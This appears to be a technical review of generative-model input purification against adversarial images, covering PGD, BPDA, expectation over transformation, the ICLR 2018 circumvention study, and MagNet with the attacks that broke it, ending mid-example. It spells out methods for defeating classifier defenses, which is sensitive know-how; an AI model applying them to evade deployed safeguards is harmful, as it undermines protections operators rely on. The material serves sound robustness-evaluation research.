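# Input Purification with Generative Models as a Defense against Adversarial Examples

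## What input purification is and how it is attacked

Input purification is a defense against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets them wrong. To undo such changes, a program called the purifier replaces each image with a nearby one that more closely resembles ordinary training data, and the classifier labels the replacement. Purifiers use generative models, which are networks that learn from a collection of images how to produce similar ones or score an image for plausibility. Since 2017, researchers have built purifiers using autoencoders, models that predict an image pixel by pixel, generative adversarial networks, energy-based models and diffusion models.

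A purifier needs no retraining of the classifier and no knowledge of the attack, so in principle it can protect a model already in service. But its robustness is harder to test than it seems. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that most of the defenses it examined, including two purifiers, had appeared robust because the standard attack lacked a usable gradient, even though adversarial examples still existed.

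### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the first report of adversarial examples in deep networks. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, a classifier $f$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

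Szegedy et al. found a nearly identical-looking adversarial image for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but a small network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the same kind of network to zero.

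Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define an adversarial example as a modified image that the classifier labels differently from the original, that a human annotator labels the same, and that lies close to the original in the space of features the human uses. Researchers cannot measure distance in that space directly, so they instead limit how much the pixels can change, and call this limit the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

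Most papers measure the change with one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most purification papers report results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every number by that much gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, but an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.74 would also let the attacker make much larger changes to a few pixels. Conventions for reporting the $\ell_2$ length vary. Athalye and colleagues divide it by the number of pixels, so a change of length 1.45 on a handwritten digit appears in their results as 0.0019.

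Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If the score of an image is $w^\top x$, the attacker adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which pushes every pixel value in the direction that raises the score. With $n$ pixel values and an average weight of magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the size of the image even though the budget per pixel stays fixed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each value moves by only about 3% of its range, but the total effect equals that of switching about 96 pixel values of average weight from black to white. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

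### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The trick becomes an attack on any differentiable classifier once the gradient of the loss takes the place of $w$. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of that gradient, the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats

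$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the true label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget if the step has left it. For $\ell_\infty$ that projection is simple clipping. For $\ell_2$ the attacker replaces the sign by the gradient scaled to unit length.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the reason for treating PGD as the standard test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and so a network that resists PGD would resist gradient attacks in general. This holds only if the gradient carries information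 about where the loss rises.

The same paper turned the attack into a defense. Adversarial training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize the loss on the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and trains on the results. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the network reached 87.3% natural accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far, so it can only fall as attacks improve. With ordinary training, the same architecture reaches 95.2% on unmodified images, about eight points higher. Adversarial training has held up under later scrutiny and became the baseline for purifiers, which are interesting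 if they beat these figures against an equally determined attacker.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defense, including all weights and how the defense draws random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw at test time. A gray-box attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier's parameters. The glossary of *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the model's outputs.

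Athalye and colleagues found these labels too overloaded and preferred to list what the defender withholds: the architecture, weights, training data, training algorithm, randomness or query access. In their view, any compelling threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. They also rejected limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This matters for purifiers because they are slow to attack as well as slow to run.

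Accuracy can be much lower in a white-box test than in a gray-box test. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compared the two on web-shop pages viewed by an AI agent, using transformations that need little compute instead of a generative model. Against an attacker unaware of the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. It fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively, when the attacker accounted for the transformation in computing gradients. The test used only 60 pages, but for each transformation the confidence intervals under the two attacks do not overlap.

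Keeping the exact purifier secret may not help much either, because an attacker without its parameters can craft adversarial images using a similar one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes running PGD against one diffusion purifier as a stand-in, averaging gradients over its randomness. The resulting images also fooled classifiers behind other purifiers, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

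An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fully specified, with knowledge of how it works. The validity of robustness claims for purifiers depends on how they perform against such attacks. A careful evaluation also runs several attacks and counts the defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds, rather than computing accuracy separately for each attack and reporting the lowest.

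### The purification idea and its two hopes

Write $T(x)$ for the purifier's output on input $x$. The defended classifier is then $f(T(x))$, with $f$ unchanged.

Purification relies on two assumptions. The first is that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, the thin set of images that resemble the training data, so a good generative model can be used to find the way back. The second is that moving an input back removes the attack without changing the object in the picture. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) stated both when it introduced purification as a family of methods. Song et al. trained a generative model on clean images only and found that it typically gave adversarial images likelihoods several orders of magnitude below those of normal images. They argued that if the purifier searches for a more probable image within a small distance of the input, the change stays imperceptible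 and the true label stays the same.

In their own experiments, random noise of the same size also pushed images out of the high-likelihood region but barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. Being off the manifold therefore does not by itself cause a misclassification. It is at best a common property of the images that gradient attacks produce.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the manifold hypothesis more directly. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, with each letter shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated. Because they knew the generating process, they could compute the closest point on the true manifold for any image. They attacked a classifier with PGD and projected the adversarial images back onto the manifold. The projection was almost always the original test image, and the distance to it was almost exactly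 the size of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They saw the same pattern on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from 50 nearest neighbors.

For a purifier this is close to the best possible news, since a perfect projection would have repaired nearly every image. The second half of their study is less welcome. They also ran the attack inside the manifold, by changing the hidden variables $z$ from which a decoder network produces an image:

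$$\max_\zeta L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

This also produced misclassified images. The changes in them are meaningful, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalization errors, meaning that the classifier has not learned the class well enough. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually involved larger pixel changes, but a perfect projector leaves them unchanged. An attacker who knows about the purifier therefore has good reason to look for them instead of off-manifold images, which the purifier repairs.

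Song and colleagues let the purifier change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount. They noted that with a large limit the purifier can change what the picture shows, while with a small one it can fail to restore the image. The limit has to exceed the attacker's budget, which a defender can only guess. Most purifiers therefore stay close to the identity on normal images, $T(x)\approx x$. This protects natural accuracy, but it also lets the attacker use the identity as a good approximation of the purifier without extra work.

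### Three ways to lose the gradient

PGD on the defended classifier needs the gradient of $f(T(x))$ with respect to $x$, and purifiers tend to make this gradient useless to the attacker. Researchers already used the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave the attacker without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues coined "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defense's design makes gradient masking unavoidable, and distinguished three kinds.

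Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A purifier that rounds pixel values, or picks the best candidate from a list, has no useful derivative. Numerical instability can also shatter gradients, as can a differentiable operation whose gradient does not point towards higher loss.

Stochastic gradients depend on random numbers drawn at test time. If the purifier adds fresh noise on every run, the gradient from one run is the gradient of a function that the defender will never evaluate again.

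Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. A purifier that improves its output over hundreds of steps, each a pass through a neural network, is in effect one extremely deep network. Its gradient is a product of so many derivatives that it can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large.

In each case PGD fails and the measured robust accuracy is high, as it would be for a classifier with few adversarial examples. Each case has its own remedy, and a purifier that combines noise with a long chain of steps may need more than one.

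### Backward pass differentiable approximation

By the chain rule, the gradient of the defended classifier is the gradient of $f$ at the purified image, multiplied by the derivative of the purifier. Only the second factor is missing or useless. Since $T(x)\approx x$, the attacker can set the derivative of $T$ to that of the identity function, which is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(T(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=T(\hat x)}$$

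The attacker runs the real purifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified one. This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In general, the attacker finds a differentiable function close to the component that is hard to differentiate, runs the real component forwards, and uses the substitute only when computing gradients backwards. The restriction to the backward pass matters. When Athalye and colleagues used a substitute in both directions against PixelDefend, the attack failed completely, presumably because they were then optimizing against a different purifier from the one deployed.

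Suppose a purifier rounds each of two pixels to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and the classifier computes one logit (a raw score before conversion to probabilities), $4u_1 - 3u_2$, from the rounded pixels $u_1$ and $u_2$. The label is A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The input (0.52, 0.58) rounds to (0.5, 0.6) and scores 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the label is A. Moving the first pixel to 0.53 does not change the score, because it still rounds to 0.5. The true gradient is zero here and almost everywhere else, so it gives PGD no direction to move in. Approximating the rounding by the identity function gives the gradient (4, −3). To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first pixel and increases the second by 0.08 each, reaching (0.44, 0.66). The purifier rounds this to (0.4, 0.7), which scores 1.6 − 2.1 = −0.5, so the label changes to B.

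Rounding gave the original input some protection. Without the purifier, the input scores 0.34, and a step of just under 0.05 in the same direction would flip the label. With the purifier, the attacker must move a pixel by more than 0.07 to cross a rounding boundary. But rounding made the input (0.56, 0.64) easier to attack. Flipping its label takes a step of about 0.046 without the purifier. With the purifier, both pixels are 0.01 from a boundary, and a step slightly larger than that changes the purified input from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.7) and the score from 0.6 to −0.1. Both inputs look perfectly robust under plain gradient steps because the gradient is flat. BPDA finds the adversarial examples that already exist but that those steps miss.

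Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues tested, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The paper that proposed it reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed for these discrete inputs, with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's hard steps with ramps when computing gradients, which reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget.

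BPDA's gradients are slightly inaccurate, so it usually needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. Their accuracy depends on how closely the substitute resembles the component it replaces. A purifier that changes images a great deal can therefore resist BPDA when the substitute is the identity, yet still be vulnerable to an attacker with a better gradient.

### Expectation over transformation

Against a randomized defense the attacker optimizes the average outcome instead of one random outcome. If $T_r$ is the purifier with random draw $r$, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, which a handful of draws $r_1,\dots,r_K$ can estimate:

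$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(T_r(x)),\,y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(T_{r_k}(x)),\,y\big)$$

The technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), began as an attack on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make images that still fool a classifier after rotation, rescaling, lighting changes and camera noise. At each step of the attack, they sampled such distortions and followed the gradient averaged over them. They used this method to design the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle, which was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints. They also found that a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger perturbation. Randomness in a defense can therefore provide some real robustness as well as obscure the gradient, and an evaluation has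 to separate the two effects.

Defenders sometimes assumed that averaging over a defense's randomness would take too much computation. One 2018 defense randomly resized each image and randomly padded it with zeros before classification. The paper proposing it described an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible, and under its strongest attack the classifier still correctly labeled 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce this to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred in all ten runs. For another randomized defense, they found that ten random draws per attack step gave useful gradients.

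When a purifier is both random and non-differentiable, an attacker can combine EOT with BPDA by running the real purifier several times, taking the classifier's gradient at each output, and averaging the gradients.

### Reparameterization and exact gradients

For purifiers that run a long optimization loop, Athalye and colleagues proposed leaving the loop out. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier does not change. With $g$ standing for the purifier, the condition is

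$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \;\text{ for all } z$$

It follows that $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$. The attacker searches for a $z$ where $h(z)$ is close to the original image but $f$ mislabels $h(z)$. The gradient passes through $h$ once and never through the purifier's loop. If the purifier projects onto the outputs of a generator network, that generator is the natural choice for $h$, and the search is then the on-manifold attack that Stutz and colleagues used to study generalization.

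An ideal purifier leaves images on its manifold unchanged, but a real one projects imperfectly and may alter even those images. An adversarial example for the ideal purifier can therefore fail against the actual one. Athalye and colleagues ran into this problem with Defense-GAN and had to fall back on BPDA.

If every step of the purifier is differentiable, an attacker can also compute the exact gradient through all of them. This can take too much memory, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate result of each step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) belongs to a line of work that avoids this problem.

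### Warning signs of obfuscated gradients

An evaluator can often notice that something is wrong with the gradients before finding a better attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviors that a sound evaluation should not show:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks. An iterative attack is strictly stronger, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can, and has the gradient besides.
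- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success. Without a limit the attacker can swap the image for another one, and no classifier survives that.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random points for this test.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The two-pixel purifier shows the fourth sign. About one in twelve points within 0.08 of the input (0.52, 0.58) gets the wrong label, so a few dozen random guesses would almost certainly find such a point, while a gradient attack started at the input never moves. In an image with 3,072 values, random search is much less likely to succeed, so its failure is little evidence of robustness.

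Published evaluations contained such signs. In the evaluation of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but 67% on adversarial images made for a different network. The evaluation of a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (a measure of how an input's distances to its neighbors are distributed) included an attack with no limit on the perturbation, which had a success rate of 0%. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list of five signs may not catch every case, so a defense that shows none of them can still be broken.

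### The ICLR 2018 case study

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two with mathematical guarantees and one claimed to be secure only against black-box attacks. They then attacked the remaining nine, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, under the threat model in each defense's own paper. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially.

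| Defense | Gradient problem | Dataset and norm | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 0% |
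| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 15% |

The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.031, except for cascade adversarial training, where it is 0.015. The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST are much easier. The detector in the third row was explicitly not intended as a defense. The attack on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded. The two defenses whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training, which changes the classifier and leaves the input unchanged.

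Several of the broken defenses could also be combined with adversarial training, but they tended to add no robustness to it. PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier was no more robust than that classifier alone. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30%. This was below the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training, because the network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to withstand a strong one.

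Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, and authors could reasonably have replied that the tools to test them properly had only just appeared. That was no longer true by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses whose authors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper examined thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had been tested this way, and circumvented every one using only published techniques. A frequent mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Some papers maximized a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect optimizer could have missed the adversarial examples.

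Tramèr et al. (2020) recommend including a defense's preprocessing steps in the attack where possible, and adding complexity only if the simple version fails. This advice applies directly to purifiers. They doubt that anyone can automate the process, because no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses they studied. A purifier's measured robust accuracy therefore depends on how much effort went into breaking that purifier.

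## MagNet: autoencoders that detect and reconstruct

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) is an early purifier that uses small neural networks to address two reasons why a classifier gets adversarial examples wrong. The image may lie far from the data manifold, where the classifier must still give an answer, or close to the manifold in a region where the classifier generalizes poorly. A detector rejects images that are far from the manifold, and a reformer, which is the purifier, moves the remaining images towards it.

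### The autoencoder

Both components are autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. An encoder turns the image into a hidden representation, and a decoder turns that back into an image. Meng and Chen trained them only on clean images, minimizing the average squared difference between each image $x$ and its reconstruction $ae(x)$. They expected the networks to reconstruct images well if they resembled the training data and poorly otherwise.

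On CIFAR-10, each autoencoder was tiny, with three convolutional layers and only three filters in each hidden layer. The hidden representation holds as many numbers as the image, so its size doesn't force the network to discard anything. Training instead pushed the network to discard information by adding Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.025 to the images, which makes it a denoising autoencoder. Later defenses combined denoisers with noise added at test time to obtain a provable guarantee of robustness.

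### Two kinds of detector

The simpler detector measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces an image:

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

The detector rejects the image if $E(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold so that the detector rejected no more than a chosen share of clean validation images. On MNIST, they used two such detectors, one with the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute changes) and one with the $\ell_2$ norm, and each could reject at most 0.1% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, they used only the $\ell_1$ version, with a limit of 0.5%. Defense-GAN later used reconstruction error for detection too.

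Reconstruction error is a weak signal when the perturbation is small. For CIFAR-10, MagNet therefore has another kind of detector, which compares the classifier's output probabilities on the image, $P = f(x)$, with those on its reconstruction, $Q = f(ae(x))$. On a clean image the two should nearly agree. On an adversarial image, even a small reconstruction error can change the probabilities a lot. The detector measures the disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average $M$:

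$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Classifiers are often so confident that their probabilities barely differ between an image and its reconstruction. If the logits for two classes are 20 and 5 on the image, and 12 and 5 on the reconstruction, the probability of the first class is above 99.9% in both cases, even though its lead has fallen from 15 to 7. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 before computing the probabilities gives 82% and 67%, a difference the detector can pick up. Meng and Chen ran one detector at temperature 10 and one at 40, and let each wrongly reject up to 1% of clean images. Low temperatures worked better against adversarial images that the classifier mislabels with low confidence, and high temperatures against those it mislabels with high confidence.

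### Reported accuracy

An image that passes every detector goes through the reformer, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. MagNet lowered natural accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen counted an adversarial image as a success for the defense if a detector rejected it or the classifier labeled its reconstruction correctly. Their figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the robust accuracy of a classifier that must label every input.

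| Attack | MNIST, no defense | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, $\ell_\infty$ | 91.1% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Iterated gradient, $\ell_2$ | 86.7% | 99.2% | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| DeepFool, $\ell_\infty$ | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\ell_2$ | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
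| Carlini-Wagner, $\ell_0$ | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

DeepFool repeatedly makes a linear approximation of the classifier and moves the input towards the approximation's nearest decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes a wrong class's logit exceed the correct class's by a chosen margin, called the confidence $\kappa$. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many pixel values change.

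Some of these tests were mild. The fast gradient sign attack on MNIST had a budget of 0.010, and the undefended classifier still got 91.1% right. More importantly, the attacker in every row computed the images against the undefended classifier, without accounting for MagNet. One sign of this is that MagNet's accuracy against the iterated $\ell_2$ attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.3% to 83.3% when the budget doubled from 0.25 to 0.50, because the detectors catch larger changes more easily. Athalye and colleagues listed a larger budget that does not help the attacker as a warning sign.

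Raising the confidence of the Carlini-Wagner attack had a similar effect. The reformer repaired most images at low confidence, and the detectors rejected most at high confidence. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dipped at intermediate confidence, where the changes were too large for the reformer to repair but too small for the detectors to catch. It stayed above 80% at every confidence level from 0 to 100, but an attacker had the best chance of success in the intermediate range.

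### Random choice among autoencoders

Meng and Chen did not claim white-box robustness. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer and classifier together, every image fooled the defense. They argued that this was unavoidable because a defended classifier is still a classifier, and any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples. A defender can at best make these examples hard to find, and can't do so by keeping details secret from a white-box attacker, who knows the whole defense.

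They turned to the gray-box setting and borrowed an idea from cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as its key is secret. MagNet's key is the choice of autoencoder. The defender trains several and picks one at random for each session, or even for each image. To keep them from being too alike, the training loss rewards each of the $n$ autoencoders for differing from their average output:

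$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x), \tfrac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)\Big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the autoencoders more diverse but their reconstructions worse. Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.2$. They then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at confidence 0 on one autoencoder at a time, with no detectors in the defense. Accuracy was essentially 0% when the defender used the attacked autoencoder and above 90% when the defender used a different one. When the defender chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was between 80% and 82%, which they reported as their gray-box result.

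That figure follows almost entirely from the number of autoencoders. The defender avoids the attacked one seven times out of eight, and seven eighths of about 92.6% is 81%. The test therefore measured how well an attack on one autoencoder transfers to another when the attacker doesn't try to make it transfer. Meng and Chen noted that a serious attacker would look for images that fool all the autoencoders at once, but they didn't run that attack.

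The comparison with cryptography is also weaker than it looks, because decrypting with a slightly wrong key yields nonsense, while autoencoders that learn to copy the same images all compute nearly the same function. An attacker who doesn't know which autoencoder the defender is using may therefore still succeed by crafting adversarial examples against a similar one.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack with local copies

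Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran the missing attack. A gray-box attacker knows the architecture and the training data, so they trained 32 autoencoders of their own, different from the 16 that the defender used. They then searched for one image $x'$ that fooled all their copies:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\, -\kappa\Big) + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

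Here $t$ is the wrong label the attack targets, $Z$ gives the classifier's logits, $R_j$ are the copied reformers, and $D_j$ are the copied detectors with thresholds $\tau_j$. The term with weight $c$ pushes every reformed version of the image towards label $t$. The term with weight $d$ is zero once no copied detector would reject the image. Binary search sets both weights.

Two choices helped the adversarial images carry over to the defender's unseen autoencoders. The attackers set the confidence to 1, so that each copy misclassified the image with some margin. They also made their detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so an image that passed theirs was likely to pass the defender's.

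| Dataset | Defense | Success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The figures cover the first 1,000 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each. Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error, so the attack met a stricter standard than the one Meng and Chen had used. With MagNet in place, attackers had to change the image by 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change was still small, since a length of 0.45 spread evenly over 3,072 values moves each by about 2/255.

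Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of copies, the confidence or the thresholds, and expected tuning to reduce the changes further. They had to write the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet themselves because the published code lacked it. They advised anyone claiming gray-box robustness to attack a trained copy of the defense. Images crafted for the undefended classifier, as in MagNet's own evaluation, are a much weaker test.

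Summing the loss over many autoencoders works like expectation over transformation, except that the attacker uses their own copies in place of the defender's random draws. MagNet's randomness came from a small family of similar networks, so averaging over other members of the family was accurate enough to guide the attack.

### An attack by someone who had never heard of MagNet

It was still possible that MagNet protected against attackers who did not know it was there, and Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested that case. They crafted images against the undefended classifier only and then passed them to MagNet. Their attack, the elastic-net attack, adds an $\ell_1$ penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

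$$\min_{x'} \; c\cdot f(x') + \|x'-x\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^p$$

Here, $f$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss and $p$ is the number of pixel values. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original $\ell_2$ attack. When $\beta > 0$, each gradient step ends by shrinking every pixel's change by $\beta$, or setting it to zero if it was smaller than $\beta$. This concentrates the attack on the pixels that matter most.

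With a suitable $\beta$, 90.2% of the elastic-net images got past MagNet on MNIST, compared with 10% for the plain Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10 the best rates were 79.8% and 52%, respectively. Both attacks worked best at middle confidence levels (15 to 20), where some images were perturbed too much for the reformer to correct but too little for the detectors to flag.

Lu and colleagues then strengthened MagNet with suggestions from Meng. On MNIST, adding two divergence detectors reduced the best attack success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%. Widening the autoencoders' hidden layers from 3 filters to 256 helped against the plain Carlini-Wagner attack but raised the elastic-net attack's success rate to 94.3% on MNIST and from 79.8% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10. This may be because a larger autoencoder copies its input more faithfully, including the concentrated changes. They also trained the autoencoders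 on absolute instead of squared error, in case MagNet was tuned to $\ell_2$ changes, but it remained vulnerable.

These results need some caution because Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNets and could not reproduce the strong results in the original paper. This matters most on CIFAR-10, where even the plain attack succeeded on half the images, whereas the original paper reported accuracy above 80% at every confidence level. The distortion figures are also unreliable. For most of the elastic-net settings on MNIST, the reported $\ell_1$ length is smaller than the $\ell_2$ length, which is impossible if both describe the same changes under the usual definitions. So the experiment shows that sparse changes get past MagNet, but not how large they have to be.

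### Why a single pass gives the attacker usable gradients

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) measured MagNet in the white-box setting as a baseline for their own purifier, *Defense-GAN*. On MNIST, their classifier A had a natural accuracy of 0.997. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 0.217 without a defense and 0.191 with MagNet. Under the Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ attack, it was 0.141 without a defense and 0.038 with MagNet. MagNet also lowered accuracy under this attack for two of their three other classifiers. They used a larger autoencoder than the original, so the exact numbers apply to their version, but Meng and Chen had found the same thing when they attacked their own reformer.

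MagNet's purifier is one pass through a few smooth layers, so the defended classifier $f(ae(x))$ is just a slightly deeper network. Backpropagation through the small added network gives the purifier's exact derivative, so an attacker doesn't need BPDA to approximate it. None of the three problems that Athalye and colleagues described occurs, because the network has no rounding, no fresh noise once the defender has picked the autoencoder, and no long loop. Defense-GAN runs hundreds of optimization steps per image, and Samangouei et al. argued that this loop should make it more resistant to white-box attacks than MagNet.

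A two-pixel example shows how an attacker uses the gradient. Suppose the two pixels are always equal in clean images, and the autoencoder has learned to replace both with their average. The classifier computes $4u_1 - 3u_2$ from the pixel values it receives and answers A if the result is above 0.5 and B if it is below. The image (0.55, 0.55) scores 0.55, so the answer is A. Without a purifier, the attacker follows the classifier's gradient (4, −3) and moves the pixels in opposite directions to (0.54, 0.56), which scores 0.48 and gets the answer B. The autoencoder averages these pixels and restores the original image (0.55, 0.55).

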